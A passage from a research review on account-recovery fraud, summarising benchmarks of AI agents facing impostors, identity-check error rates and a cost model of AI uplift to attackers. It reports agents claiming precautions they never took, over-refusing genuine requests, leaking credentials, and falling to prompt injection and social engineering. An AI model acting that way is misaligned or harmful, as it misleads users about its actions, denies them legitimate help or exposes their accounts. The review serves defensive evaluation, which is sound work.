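The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, intervened in 96.3% of the fraudulent conversations and 1.7% of the genuine ones. The small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, intervened in 24.2% of the fraudulent conversations and 31.7% of the genuine ones, so its warnings were misleading as a sign of fraud. None of the five models explicitly endorsed a harmful request, so all of them, including Qwen2.5-7B, would have received a perfect score on a test that looked only for such endorsements.

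Models often intervened for the wrong reason. They had particular trouble when the contact might be a real person but had no control over the property. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of 60 such cases and never identified the problem. Claude intervened in 51 and identified the problem at its first intervention in 16 of them. Account recovery poses much the same problem, since a claimant may give a real name and true details and still not own the account. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models were advising a renter rather than guarding an account, and the deceiver's messages were fixed in advance, so the deceiver could not adapt to a refusal. Some of the models were also old by then, including the GPT-4o version, which dated from August 2024.

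### Agents that can act on what they believe

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) tested models as personal assistants in a simulated world of more than 30 applications, where each had access to its user's money, contacts and passwords. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, could only send messages from outside and adjusted its approach as the conversation went on. An attack succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorised payment or gave away sensitive information. The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, drew on real fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists.

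Every model failed some of the time. On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6 and 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B, with the other nine models in between. On the English tasks, which were not run on GPT-6, attack success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. A company that tests a support assistant in only one language learns rather little about how it will behave in another. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 18.1% in Chinese to 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's fell from 52.5% to 38.8%.

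The assistants rarely checked what they were told. On average they verified about 14.5% of the points they could have verified in the Chinese tasks, and no model reached 32%. Sometimes they claimed to have taken a precaution, such as calling the police, without using any tool to do it. An instruction to be careful cut the success rate of attacks on the model GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%, but it also raised the number of these invented actions from 187 to 221.

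For GPT-5.4, the same kind of instruction cut successful attacks in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when He and colleagues gave the models harmless requests from real contacts, GPT-5.4 refused 45% without the added instruction and 55% with it. In a recovery system, those refusals would be false rejections. GPT-5.4 also lost its near-immunity when the attacker used prompt injection, which means mixing commands aimed at the software into the conversation. Those attacks succeeded 45% of the time.

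Most of the other models made the opposite mistake. They completed more than 86% of the genuine requests but checked first in fewer than 28% of cases, so they were right mainly because the people asking were honest. Training worked better than instructions alone. After Qwen3-8B was trained against an attacker that kept devising new tasks, the success rate of the Chinese attacks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The model completed 87.5% of the genuine requests, 77.5% of them after a proper check, and wrongly refused 5%.

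The tasks came in four levels of difficulty, and attack success rates jumped at the third. At that level, the assistant could no longer reach anyone to confirm a story, and the attacker also gained much richer information about the victim, including past transactions and medical records. Either change could have caused the jump, so the design does not quite show that the ability to verify is the main defence, as He and colleagues conclude. The richer information is a plausible cause because leaked personal data also helps human impostors deceive human staff.

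The study's comparison of human-written and model-written attack plans bears more directly on what attackers gain from AI. People took about an hour to write each plan. When models wrote the plans instead, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 84.3% to at most 31.3%, because their plans asked for implausible sums or referred to things that did not exist in the victim's life. The models were given only a topic and a difficulty level, and might have done better with more information. An AI conducted the conversation in both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether AI made the deception cheaper or more successful than it would have been with a human attacker.

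### Agents that hold the passwords

An assistant with access to its owner's mail and passwords controls the recovery channel for many other accounts. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such an assistant would give those passwords to an impostor website. The researchers built 15 fictional services in a closed test environment and paired deceptive requests with genuine ones. In each test, the user either told the assistant to sign in at a given address or only asked it to sort an inbox in which one message, genuine or fraudulent, requested a sign-in. The researchers counted a leak only when the assistant submitted the user's information to an unauthorised destination.

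| Model | Told to sign in: leaked | Told to sign in: genuine task not done | Sorting inbox: leaked | Sorting inbox: genuine task not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
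| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

A seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in 76.7% of the cases where the user told it to sign in. The agents tended to treat an address as authorised because the user or an email had supplied it. They leaked less when sorting an inbox, but they also left far more genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues count all of these undone requests as false refusals, which seems harsh, because a person who asks an assistant to sort the mail might be happy to sign in themselves.

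Telling an agent the official address and instructing it to check for a match worked better than general caution. When the user had asked for a sign-in, this reduced leaks and increased completed tasks for five of the seven models. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% with no guidance to 22.4%. When the user's wording was cautious, agents often avoided leaks by not acting. In the inbox setting, the five proprietary models had leak rates of at most 3.1% with this wording, but they completed at most 4.2% of the genuine tasks.

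The researchers also tested fraudulent messages about real needs, such as a bill that was actually due. The agent could finish the task safely by ignoring the link and going to the genuine site, whose address was in its records. The best model did this without leaking anything in 27.7% of 672 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, although it also leaked nothing. The study calls finishing the task safely "recovery", which here does not mean regaining a lost account.

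### When the trusted channel is the one in doubt

An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) came closest to an account-recovery request. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts, stored memory and access to Discord, a chat service. The study was exploratory and gives no success rates, but it offers some evidence about persistence, because several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded.

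In another trial, a researcher emailed two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6, and claimed to be their owner. The email said that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly disbelieved it. To confirm their decision, they messaged the same Discord account that the email said was compromised, asked whether the person using it was still the owner, and accepted a yes as proof.

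If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer. The two agents also reassured each other, but their agreement added no evidence because both relied on the same Discord account.

The researcher then offered other evidence, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. The agents rejected it on the reasonable ground that a claimant should not choose what counts as proof. They had no trusted third party to consult and no other check to offer, so they would also have refused an owner who had lost both accounts.

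## How well remote identity checks detect forged documents, faces and voices

An identity check could in principle settle the dispute that those two agents could not resolve, because a passport and a face do not depend on either of the accounts in doubt. But it must tell real documents and people from fake ones. In US government tests using forged documents and false faces shown to a camera, a few commercial products did this well, but many did not. Researchers know much less about attacks that bypass the camera or imitate a voice.

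### What each check compares

A document check compares photographs of a passport or driving licence with what genuine ones look like, including their layout and security features. Temoshok and colleagues define the document false acceptance rate as the share of processed fraudulent documents that the system classifies as valid, and the document false rejection rate as the share of processed genuine documents that it classifies as invalid. Neither rate counts attempts in which the photograph is too poor for the software to process, although the person holding the document still hasn't got in.

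Face comparison software converts each image into a list of numbers and scores how alike two lists are. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it counts as a match, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it doesn't. Testers usually find the false match rate by comparing images of different volunteers.

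A liveness check is active if it requires the user to do something and passive if it only analyses the image. Both kinds can wrongly accept an attack or reject a live person.

Voice recognition software compares a new recording with one the customer made earlier. It can make the same two errors as face comparison, and it needs its own liveness check because a replayed or cloned voice sounds like the customer. A passport has a portrait but no voice recording, so a bank can use voice to recognise an existing customer but not to check a new one against a document. Voice therefore matters more in account recovery than at enrolment.

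### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Testers describe a liveness check with two rates, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

APCER = attacks of one type classified as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine attempts classified as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack, because an average over many easy-to-detect attacks and a few hard ones can hide a complete failure on the hard ones. NIST's 7% limit applies to a related measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the false face both passes the liveness check and matches the victim.

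A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a system accepts attackers or how often it refuses genuine users. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested a liveness system against software that replaces a person's face with someone else's in live video. Six volunteers completed 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with a swapped face. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then made a random series of movements. The system classified 94.4% of the sessions correctly. It accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

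The 94.4% accuracy depends on the mix of sessions, two thirds of which were attacks. If only one session in a hundred were an attack, the same two error rates would give an accuracy of about 89% (0.99 × 88.9% + 0.01 × 97.2%). With that mix, a system that accepted everybody would be 99% accurate. Buyers therefore can't tell from an advertised accuracy of 99% whether a system detects any attacks, unless the vendor also gives both error rates.

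The error rates are uncertain because there were few sessions. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 3% to 26% for genuine users refused and about 0.3% to 10% for attacks accepted. The true uncertainty is greater because each volunteer contributed 18 sessions, so they weren't fully independent. Firc and colleagues also excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. A service would normally treat a genuine user who timed out as refused and an attacker who timed out as stopped, so both of its error rates could differ from the published ones.

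The experiment gives better evidence on whether the movements helped. The researchers measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the movements. But against one of the two face-swapping programs, one category of movement gave weaker evidence than holding still. Firc and colleagues advise services to retest their challenges as attackers' software changes.

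A good AUC doesn't guarantee a usable detector, because a service still has to choose how suspicious a session must look before it refuses the user. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, trained software to recognise one class of injection attack, using 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The AUC was above 0.9. The researchers, who work for an identity-verification company, then set the detector at three levels of strictness:

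| Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

A vendor could truthfully say this detector stops 99.9% of attacks, but at that setting it would also turn away more than nine in ten honest customers. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend a loose setting, with other checks behind it to catch the attacks it misses, and they report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results. The bottom row is less precise than it looks because the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing, which is about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is roughly half an attack.

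### What zero successes prove

Vendors sometimes report that no attack succeeded at all. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts with one type of forgery and the system stops every one. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would get through about 100 times. For large samples, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

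The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is hard to arrange. Three hundred attempts with the same mask on the same phone are closer to one independent attempt than to 300, because software that recognises the mask once will probably recognise it again. Varying the forgeries, people and devices makes the result more meaningful.

The bound covers only the types of attack the testers tried, however many attempts they make. A system that rejected 300 printed photographs might still accept every altered video. The bound also doesn't account for an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes approach.

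### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has twice invited companies to submit identity-check products to a test facility in Maryland. *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, a guide from the trade publication Biometric Update, covers the first round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). The second was the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Both had separate tracks for documents, face comparison and liveness, and both withheld the companies' names. Several companies that did well have since identified themselves, so the results vendors quote publicly are likely to be better than average.

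For each measure in the rally, the department set a minimum standard and a stricter goal. The table shows how many systems met at least the minimum for documents and liveness:

| Check | Systems tested | Met the limit for forgeries or attacks accepted | Met the limit for genuine documents or users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

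Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of the seven systems tested met the limits for both accepting forgeries and refusing genuine documents. Another refused 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. A third was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document, as it refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forgeries.

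The rally used identity cards from only two states, Maryland and California, and a Homeland Security laboratory helped supply the forgeries. The ranking might change with other documents. The earlier round tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. Performance varied with the issuing state and the phone that took the photograph. The department didn't publish detailed results from that track, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. NIST adopted this figure, which is why its limits for documents are much looser than its limits for faces.

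Face comparison was much stronger. The rally tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high when the impostor belonged to the same demographic groups as the victim. Only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptably low, so at least three of the ten that met the minimum standards did not.

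The earlier round found a similar effect, with demographically matched impostors about ten times as successful as random ones. A system that wrongly matches one random pair in 10,000, the most NIST allows, would wrongly match about one similar pair in 900 if its rate rose elevenfold. The random-pair rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can choose whom to impersonate. One in 900 is still low, which helps explain why attackers use forged media.

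Liveness checks fell between the other two. The earlier round tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, and the worst accepted 41%. The median passive system refused no genuine users, but the worst refused 38%. Active systems failed for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and for 20% of those aged 46 and over. By comparison, NIST's rule for biometric verification allows the error rate for any sex, age or skin-tone group to be at most 25% worse than the overall rate.

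Security results varied even more. One system let through 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, while the median system let through 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, and Homeland Security concluded that both designs can provide strong security. The perfect scores are stronger evidence if each system faced more attacks. If each faced all 1,200, the upper bound on the true failure rate of a system with a perfect score would be about 0.25%. If the department divided the attacks evenly among the 21 systems, each faced about 57, and the upper bound would be about 5%.

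Most vendors of passive systems in the rally had favoured convenience over security. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit for genuine users refused, but only one met the limit for attacks accepted. That system accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, and took 2.3 seconds. The active system that met every minimum standard accepted 3.3% of attacks and refused 4.8% of genuine users, and took users 23 seconds on average. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* also describes an active system that stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

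### Voices

None of these tracks tested voices, and their error rates do not apply to voice checks. A face check can ask the user to move and can compare many frames of video, but a voice check over the phone has only sound, and the line removes part of it. The service also doesn't control the caller's microphone, so it may be unable to tell whether a false voice came from a loudspeaker held to the phone (a presentation attack) or entered the call electronically (an injection attack).

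NIST counts voice patterns as biometrics, so a service that used them for remote identity verification would have to meet the same limits as for faces. But the false match rate comes from comparing ordinary speakers, so it doesn't measure how often a cloned voice would pass. To find that out for its phone line, a bank would need to test the check with cloned voices over telephone connections, and also count how many real customers it rejects.

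### Attacks that bypass the camera

NIST requires tests of presentation attack detection to follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 (*Biometric presentation attack detection*, 2023). The standard sets out how to measure a detector's performance, report the results and classify known types of attack. It covers only attacks at the camera or other capture device, and it does not assess the overall security of the system. If a vendor says it tested a product under this standard, the buyer knows the test method but still needs the two error rates and the list of attacks.

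*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, explains a gap in the ISO/IEC series, which describes nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system but deals only with the presentation of a face, finger or other feature to the sensor. The omission mattered less where the service owned the camera, as at a border gate. In a remote check, the claimant owns the phone or computer and can replace the camera's data before the verification software receives it.

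Firc and colleagues used the ISO/IEC standard's error rates, but the standard did not strictly cover their experiment because they injected all their face swaps. Their result supports NIST's view that liveness checks give some protection against injection. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026), a larger survey with less encouraging results, examined the age checks on 154 adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. The researchers identified 15 companies that supplied the checks, ten of which offered to estimate age from a selfie. They tried several kinds of false media against each of the ten, by presentation and by injection, and recorded whether any of the first three attempts succeeded.

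All ten providers accepted at least one injection attack, and five also accepted at least one presentation attack. No single form of attack worked against all ten. These counts cannot be compared with an APCER, because a provider that accepted one attempt in three counts the same as one that accepted every attempt.

Banks' identity checks may work better than adult websites' age checks. An age check only needs a face that looks adult, while a bank needs a particular person's face, and often a document and other evidence. Adult websites and their suppliers also want to avoid delays that drive visitors away, and they don't lose a customer's savings when a check fails. Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may mainly want to prevent casual access by minors, not to stop determined attackers. They reply that the checks collect sensitive personal data from every adult who uses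 them, which is hard to justify if the checks are easy to evade. However, they also judged checks that combine a document with a selfie to be largely ineffective in practice, and those are closer to what banks use.

Because false media can look convincing, some researchers look for evidence outside the picture. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded how a phone moves while its owner takes a selfie, in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*. They compared 375 genuine recordings from 30 people with 35 recordings that stood in for attacks. One detector accepted 43.8% of the stand-ins and refused no genuine users. Another accepted 32.0% of the stand-ins and refused 2.4% of genuine users.

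The results behind those averages varied widely by type of stand-in. Several detectors rejected every example of one type, but every detector accepted at least 67.8% of another. The perfect scores came from only six recordings, and by the calculation above, no successes in six attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 39%. All the genuine recordings came from one phone model, with each person seated and recorded in a single session, and none of the stand-ins was a real injection attack. Rantahalvari and colleagues therefore present movement as supporting evidence for a decision based mainly on other checks.

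In account recovery, the service may already hold a photograph of the account's owner, which gives it another source of evidence. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for bank-style checks that compares each frame of a video with the registered photograph and with the next frame. A swapped face may match the photograph well enough to pass a face comparison and still vary in apparent identity from frame to frame. The method depends on the registered photograph being genuine, so it gives no protection if the person who enrolled was an impostor.

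The new detector's lead over an earlier one depended heavily on the test videos. Its AUC was 1.5 percentage points higher on videos from the collection used for training, and 21.5 points higher on an unfamiliar collection. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought the two detectors nearly equal. Poor image quality can also reverse a ranking. Two other detectors were more accurate than the new one on clear video from unfamiliar sources, but blurring the video reduced their accuracy much more. An attacker chooses both the forgery software and the video quality, so a laboratory score on clean, familiar material is close to the best result the service can expect.

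### Rules for forged media

To counter injected and forged media, NIST's current guidelines (Temoshok et al.) require a service to seek evidence that the media came from a real sensor and to analyse everything the applicant submits for signs of alteration. The service must also test its analysis software on forged and genuine material to measure how often each is misclassified. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, that staff review the software's decisions and that the service look for traces of known AI tools.

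When staff check applicants by video call, the service must train the staff to notice signs of manipulation and must ask applicants to perform unpredictable actions. Firc and colleagues' results support asking for such actions, though some actions expose a forgery better than others.

The guidelines set no maximum error rate for any of this. A service whose detector missed half of the forgeries in its tests could comply with the forged-media rules if it had measured and recorded that miss rate. The service must also publish its test results for face comparison and document checks. It has to disclose which forgeries its media analysis missed, and how often, only to organisations that rely on the check, and only if they ask. Outsiders can therefore compare products more easily on the older kinds of attack than on the newer ones.

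These rules have no separate category for AI. NIST treats it as a way for attackers to carry out known threats or increase their scale, for example by generating a forged document. This fits how document checks work, because accepting a forgery is the same error whether a person or a model made it.

CEN's specification, CEN/TS 18099, provides a framework for testing injection attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 lacks. It separates the method of getting false data into the system from the false data itself, because a service can defend against either. It sets levels of difficulty for the tests and includes trials with legitimate users, so a product cannot do well by rejecting everyone. It leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard, so a remote service needs both kinds of test.

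Few products have had time to be tested under the CEN specification, which was approved provisionally in October 2024 and has since been issued in a 2025 edition. Rantahalvari and colleagues note that European requirements for identity checks by trust services, such as providers of electronic signatures, now call for independent testing under it. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering such tests in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The same article gives 2027 as the expected date for an international equivalent, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which is still a working draft. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the ISO/IEC standard will probably weight attacks by their complexity. A separate ISO/IEC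 project on testing deepfake detectors is at an early stage.

CEN/TS 18099 also rates the effort behind an attack, which an error rate doesn't measure. The rating depends on the time and expertise the attacker needed, their knowledge of the product, their equipment, their access to the system and to the victim's biometric data, and how closely they were watched. These factors are rated separately for working out how to defeat the product (identification) and for using the attack against a target (exploitation). An attack that takes an expert a month to work out may take a novice ten minutes to repeat, and AI could reduce either time without changing how often the check is fooled.

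## Measuring uplift as cost per compromised account

Cost per compromised account is the attacker's total spending divided by the number of accounts taken over, so it reflects both how quickly an attacker can repeat a deception and how often it works. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing this cost with and without AI.

### What counts as uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model beyond what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio:

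U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people achieved five times as much with AI as without it. The people without AI keep their search engines and other ordinary tools, since otherwise the ratio would include the benefit of using a search engine. If performance means accounts taken over per dollar, the ratio is the baseline cost per account divided by the cost per account with AI.

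AI could help attackers in four ways: attempts might succeed more often, each attempt might cost less, one attacker might run more attempts at once, or people who could not have tried before might now be able to. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls the last of these "capability uplift" and uses "throughput uplift" for gains in speed and scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds "target uplift", the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims.

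A cost ratio doesn't capture an increase in the number of accounts an attacker can take over in a day. If AI lets an attacker hold ten calls at once instead of one, and each call costs the same as before, the attacker takes over ten times as many accounts in a day, but the cost per account doesn't change and the ratio stays at 1. Studies therefore need to report accounts taken over per day as well as cost per account.

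The ratio also can't be calculated for a novice who could never have taken over an account without AI, because there is no baseline cost to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small test, though, a baseline group can fail every time by chance. If it fails all 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%.

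### The formula and a worked example

Let F be what the attacker spends once on preparation, c the cost of each attempt, N the number of attempts and p the share that succeed. The attacker spends F + cN and takes over pN accounts, so:

cost per compromised account = (F/N + c) ÷ p

uplift = baseline cost per account ÷ cost per account with AI

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) used much the same calculation for fraudulent phone calls, dividing the cost per AI call by the success rate.

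The following table uses invented numbers and leaves out the fixed cost F for now. In the baseline, each attempt costs $6 in labour and $4 in other expenses, such as phone lines and data about the victim.

| | Labour | Other costs | Success rate | Cost per account | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $6.00 | $4.00 | 2% | $500 | – |
| With AI | $0.50 | $4.00 | 2% | $225 | 2.2 |
| With AI, after detection improves | $0.50 | $4.00 | 1% | $450 | 1.1 |

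AI cuts the labour cost by more than nine tenths, but the cost per account by only a little more than half. If the service then starts detecting the AI attempts and halves their success rate, nearly all of the saving per account disappears. The saving would fall to zero at a success rate of 0.9%.

Fixed costs can outweigh the savings in a small campaign. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, estimated that building an AI system to write personalised phishing emails took about 260 hours, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. If the attacker in the invented example had to pay that much to save $5.50 per attempt, AI would become cheaper only after about 2,930 attempts. The average cost per compromised account would be about $1,030 after 1,000 attempts, twice the baseline, and about $233 after 100,000. An attacker who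 could copy or buy a finished tool would pay much less upfront and break even sooner.

### What an average cost can hide

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured cost this way for a different kind of attack. They gave AI agents 39 hacking challenges from security competitions and divided each model's total spending by the number of challenges it solved, counting refusals as failures. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the challenges at $1.16 each. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved only 9%, but at $0.42 each, the lowest cost of any model tested. Refusing uses very little computing time, so a model that is nearly useless to an attacker can look cheap unless its success rate is reported with its cost.

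An average can also understate what the last few successes cost. When Kassianik and colleagues limited DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, to $0.80 per run, it solved 76% of the challenges at $1.03 each. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86% at $1.45 each. The extra successes cost about $4.60 each. An attacker would pay for them only if each was worth at least that much, so the "cost with AI" depends on the spending limit the attacker chooses.

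Sometimes an attacker gains by choosing the more expensive method. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, searched an archive of half a million business emails for passwords. A conventional scanner found just over 300 for $1.50, about half a cent each. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100, about 10 cents each at the lower price. Measured by average cost per password, the uplift is far below 1. But Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is the better choice whenever a password is worth more than $0.40, because the archive holds a limited number and the scanner misses half of those the model finds. The same applies to account takeover if an attacker has a short list of targets and cannot move on to new ones.

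### The bottleneck limit

However good AI becomes at one part of an attack, the attacker still has to pay for the rest. If a component makes up a share s of the baseline cost, removing it completely leaves 1 − s, so the uplift can be at most:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Reducing a component that makes up 30% of the cost can give an uplift of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. In the invented example, labour was 60% of the cost, so reducing labour alone can give an uplift of at most 2.5. The first AI scenario already reaches 2.2, so better AI could add very little unless it also reduced the other $4 of cost or raised the success rate.

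Labour can be a much larger share of a fraud's cost. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that about 87% of the workforce in romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters feign a relationship to get money, handled repetitive text conversations. If these workers also accounted for 87% of costs, fully automating the conversations would give an uplift of at most 7.7. Managers and specialists probably cost more per head than people who type from scripts, so the real limit is likely lower.

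Automation also replaces labour with other costs. A scammer using AI still has to pay for the computing time behind every conversation, as *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out about fraud on online marketplaces. People may still do some of the tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where AI agents can post jobs for people, found four listings for someone to act as an identity proxy, at a median of $60 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes would cost $10, as much as a whole attempt in the invented baseline.

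The success rate has bottlenecks too. Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps and multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds if the previous one did. Three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 20% give an overall rate of 2%. If AI made the 50% step certain to succeed, the overall rate would rise only to 4%, whereas making either 20% step certain would raise it to 10%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recommend finding the steps that hold attackers back and testing AI on those. For example, if nearly all attackers fail a service's face check, a model that writes flawless emails offers them little uplift.

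### Why small tests may not predict large campaigns

The formula treats c and p as constants, but both can change as the number of attempts grows. Services limit how often anyone can try to recover an account, so an attacker who wants more attempts needs more targets, and later targets may be less promising. When a service blocks a phone number or device, replacing it adds to the attacker's cost per attempt.

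Large campaigns are also easier to notice. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, observes that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals. Automation makes detection easier still when every attempt has the same telltale features, because a defender who recognises one attempt can recognise the others. For example, copies of one AI agent may share a voice and habits that would vary among human callers.

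*Hack for Hire*, an investigation of services that break into email accounts for a fee, gives a real example that predates current AI. The researchers hired 27 services to attack accounts they had set up. Three got in, all using the same automated sign-in process. Google built a signature from the traces this process left and found 372 accounts that it had targeted between March and October 2018. Google later added new defences, and two of the services nearly doubled their prices, although the researchers could not tell whether the defences caused the increase.

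*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even low success rates remain profitable when attackers can make huge numbers of attempts, particularly as AI becomes cheaper to run. The point about cheaper AI is sound, but volume alone helps only by spreading the fixed cost. Once F/N is negligible, an attacker who spends more on each account than it brings in will lose money however many attempts they make. Mass attacks with a low success rate stay profitable only if the cost of an attempt falls at least as fast as the chance of success.

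### Whose labour is AI replacing?

AI can save an attacker less money when labour is cheap. If the attacker in the invented example paid a tenth as much, labour would cost $0.60 per attempt without AI and $0.05 with it. The same technology would then cut the cost per account from $230 to $202.50, an uplift of only 1.14.

Heiding and colleagues' data show the effect in a real experiment. Emails written by human experts and emails written by AI both led about 54% of recipients to click a link, but the experts spent 30 minutes on each email, while the AI system needed one minute of human time. The published profit figures imply hourly wages of about $34.50 in the United States and $2.20 for the global average. Dividing the cost of an email by its click rate gives:

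| Hourly wage | Cost per click, human expert | Cost per click, AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.50 | $32 | $1.16 | 27 |
| $2.20 | $2.05 | $0.16 | 13 |

The lower wage halves the uplift, but AI still has a large advantage. For phone calls, human workers may be the better option. Heiding wrote in an online discussion that a worker earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, but expected this to change in the coming years. A study that calculates costs only at US wages will therefore overstate AI's benefit to criminals who can hire people for much less.

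These figures are for clicks, and an attacker must complete several more steps after a click to compromise an account. If those steps need human work, the uplift per account will be smaller than 27 or 13.

### Cheaper attacks can still lose money

Herley's condition for a financially motivated attack is E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attempt, counting failures, and C is the average cost. C includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and the second is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. If so, halving the cost of a compromised account would not double the thefts.

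AI can cut an attacker's costs sharply and still leave the attacker with a loss. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phishing email brings in $136 and tried several values for the share of clicks that lead to money. At US wages and the lowest share, 0.6%, an attacker would lose about $34 an hour using human experts and about $11 using AI. At 2.35%, the attacker would still lose $31 an hour using experts but would earn $66 using AI. The $66 figure is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

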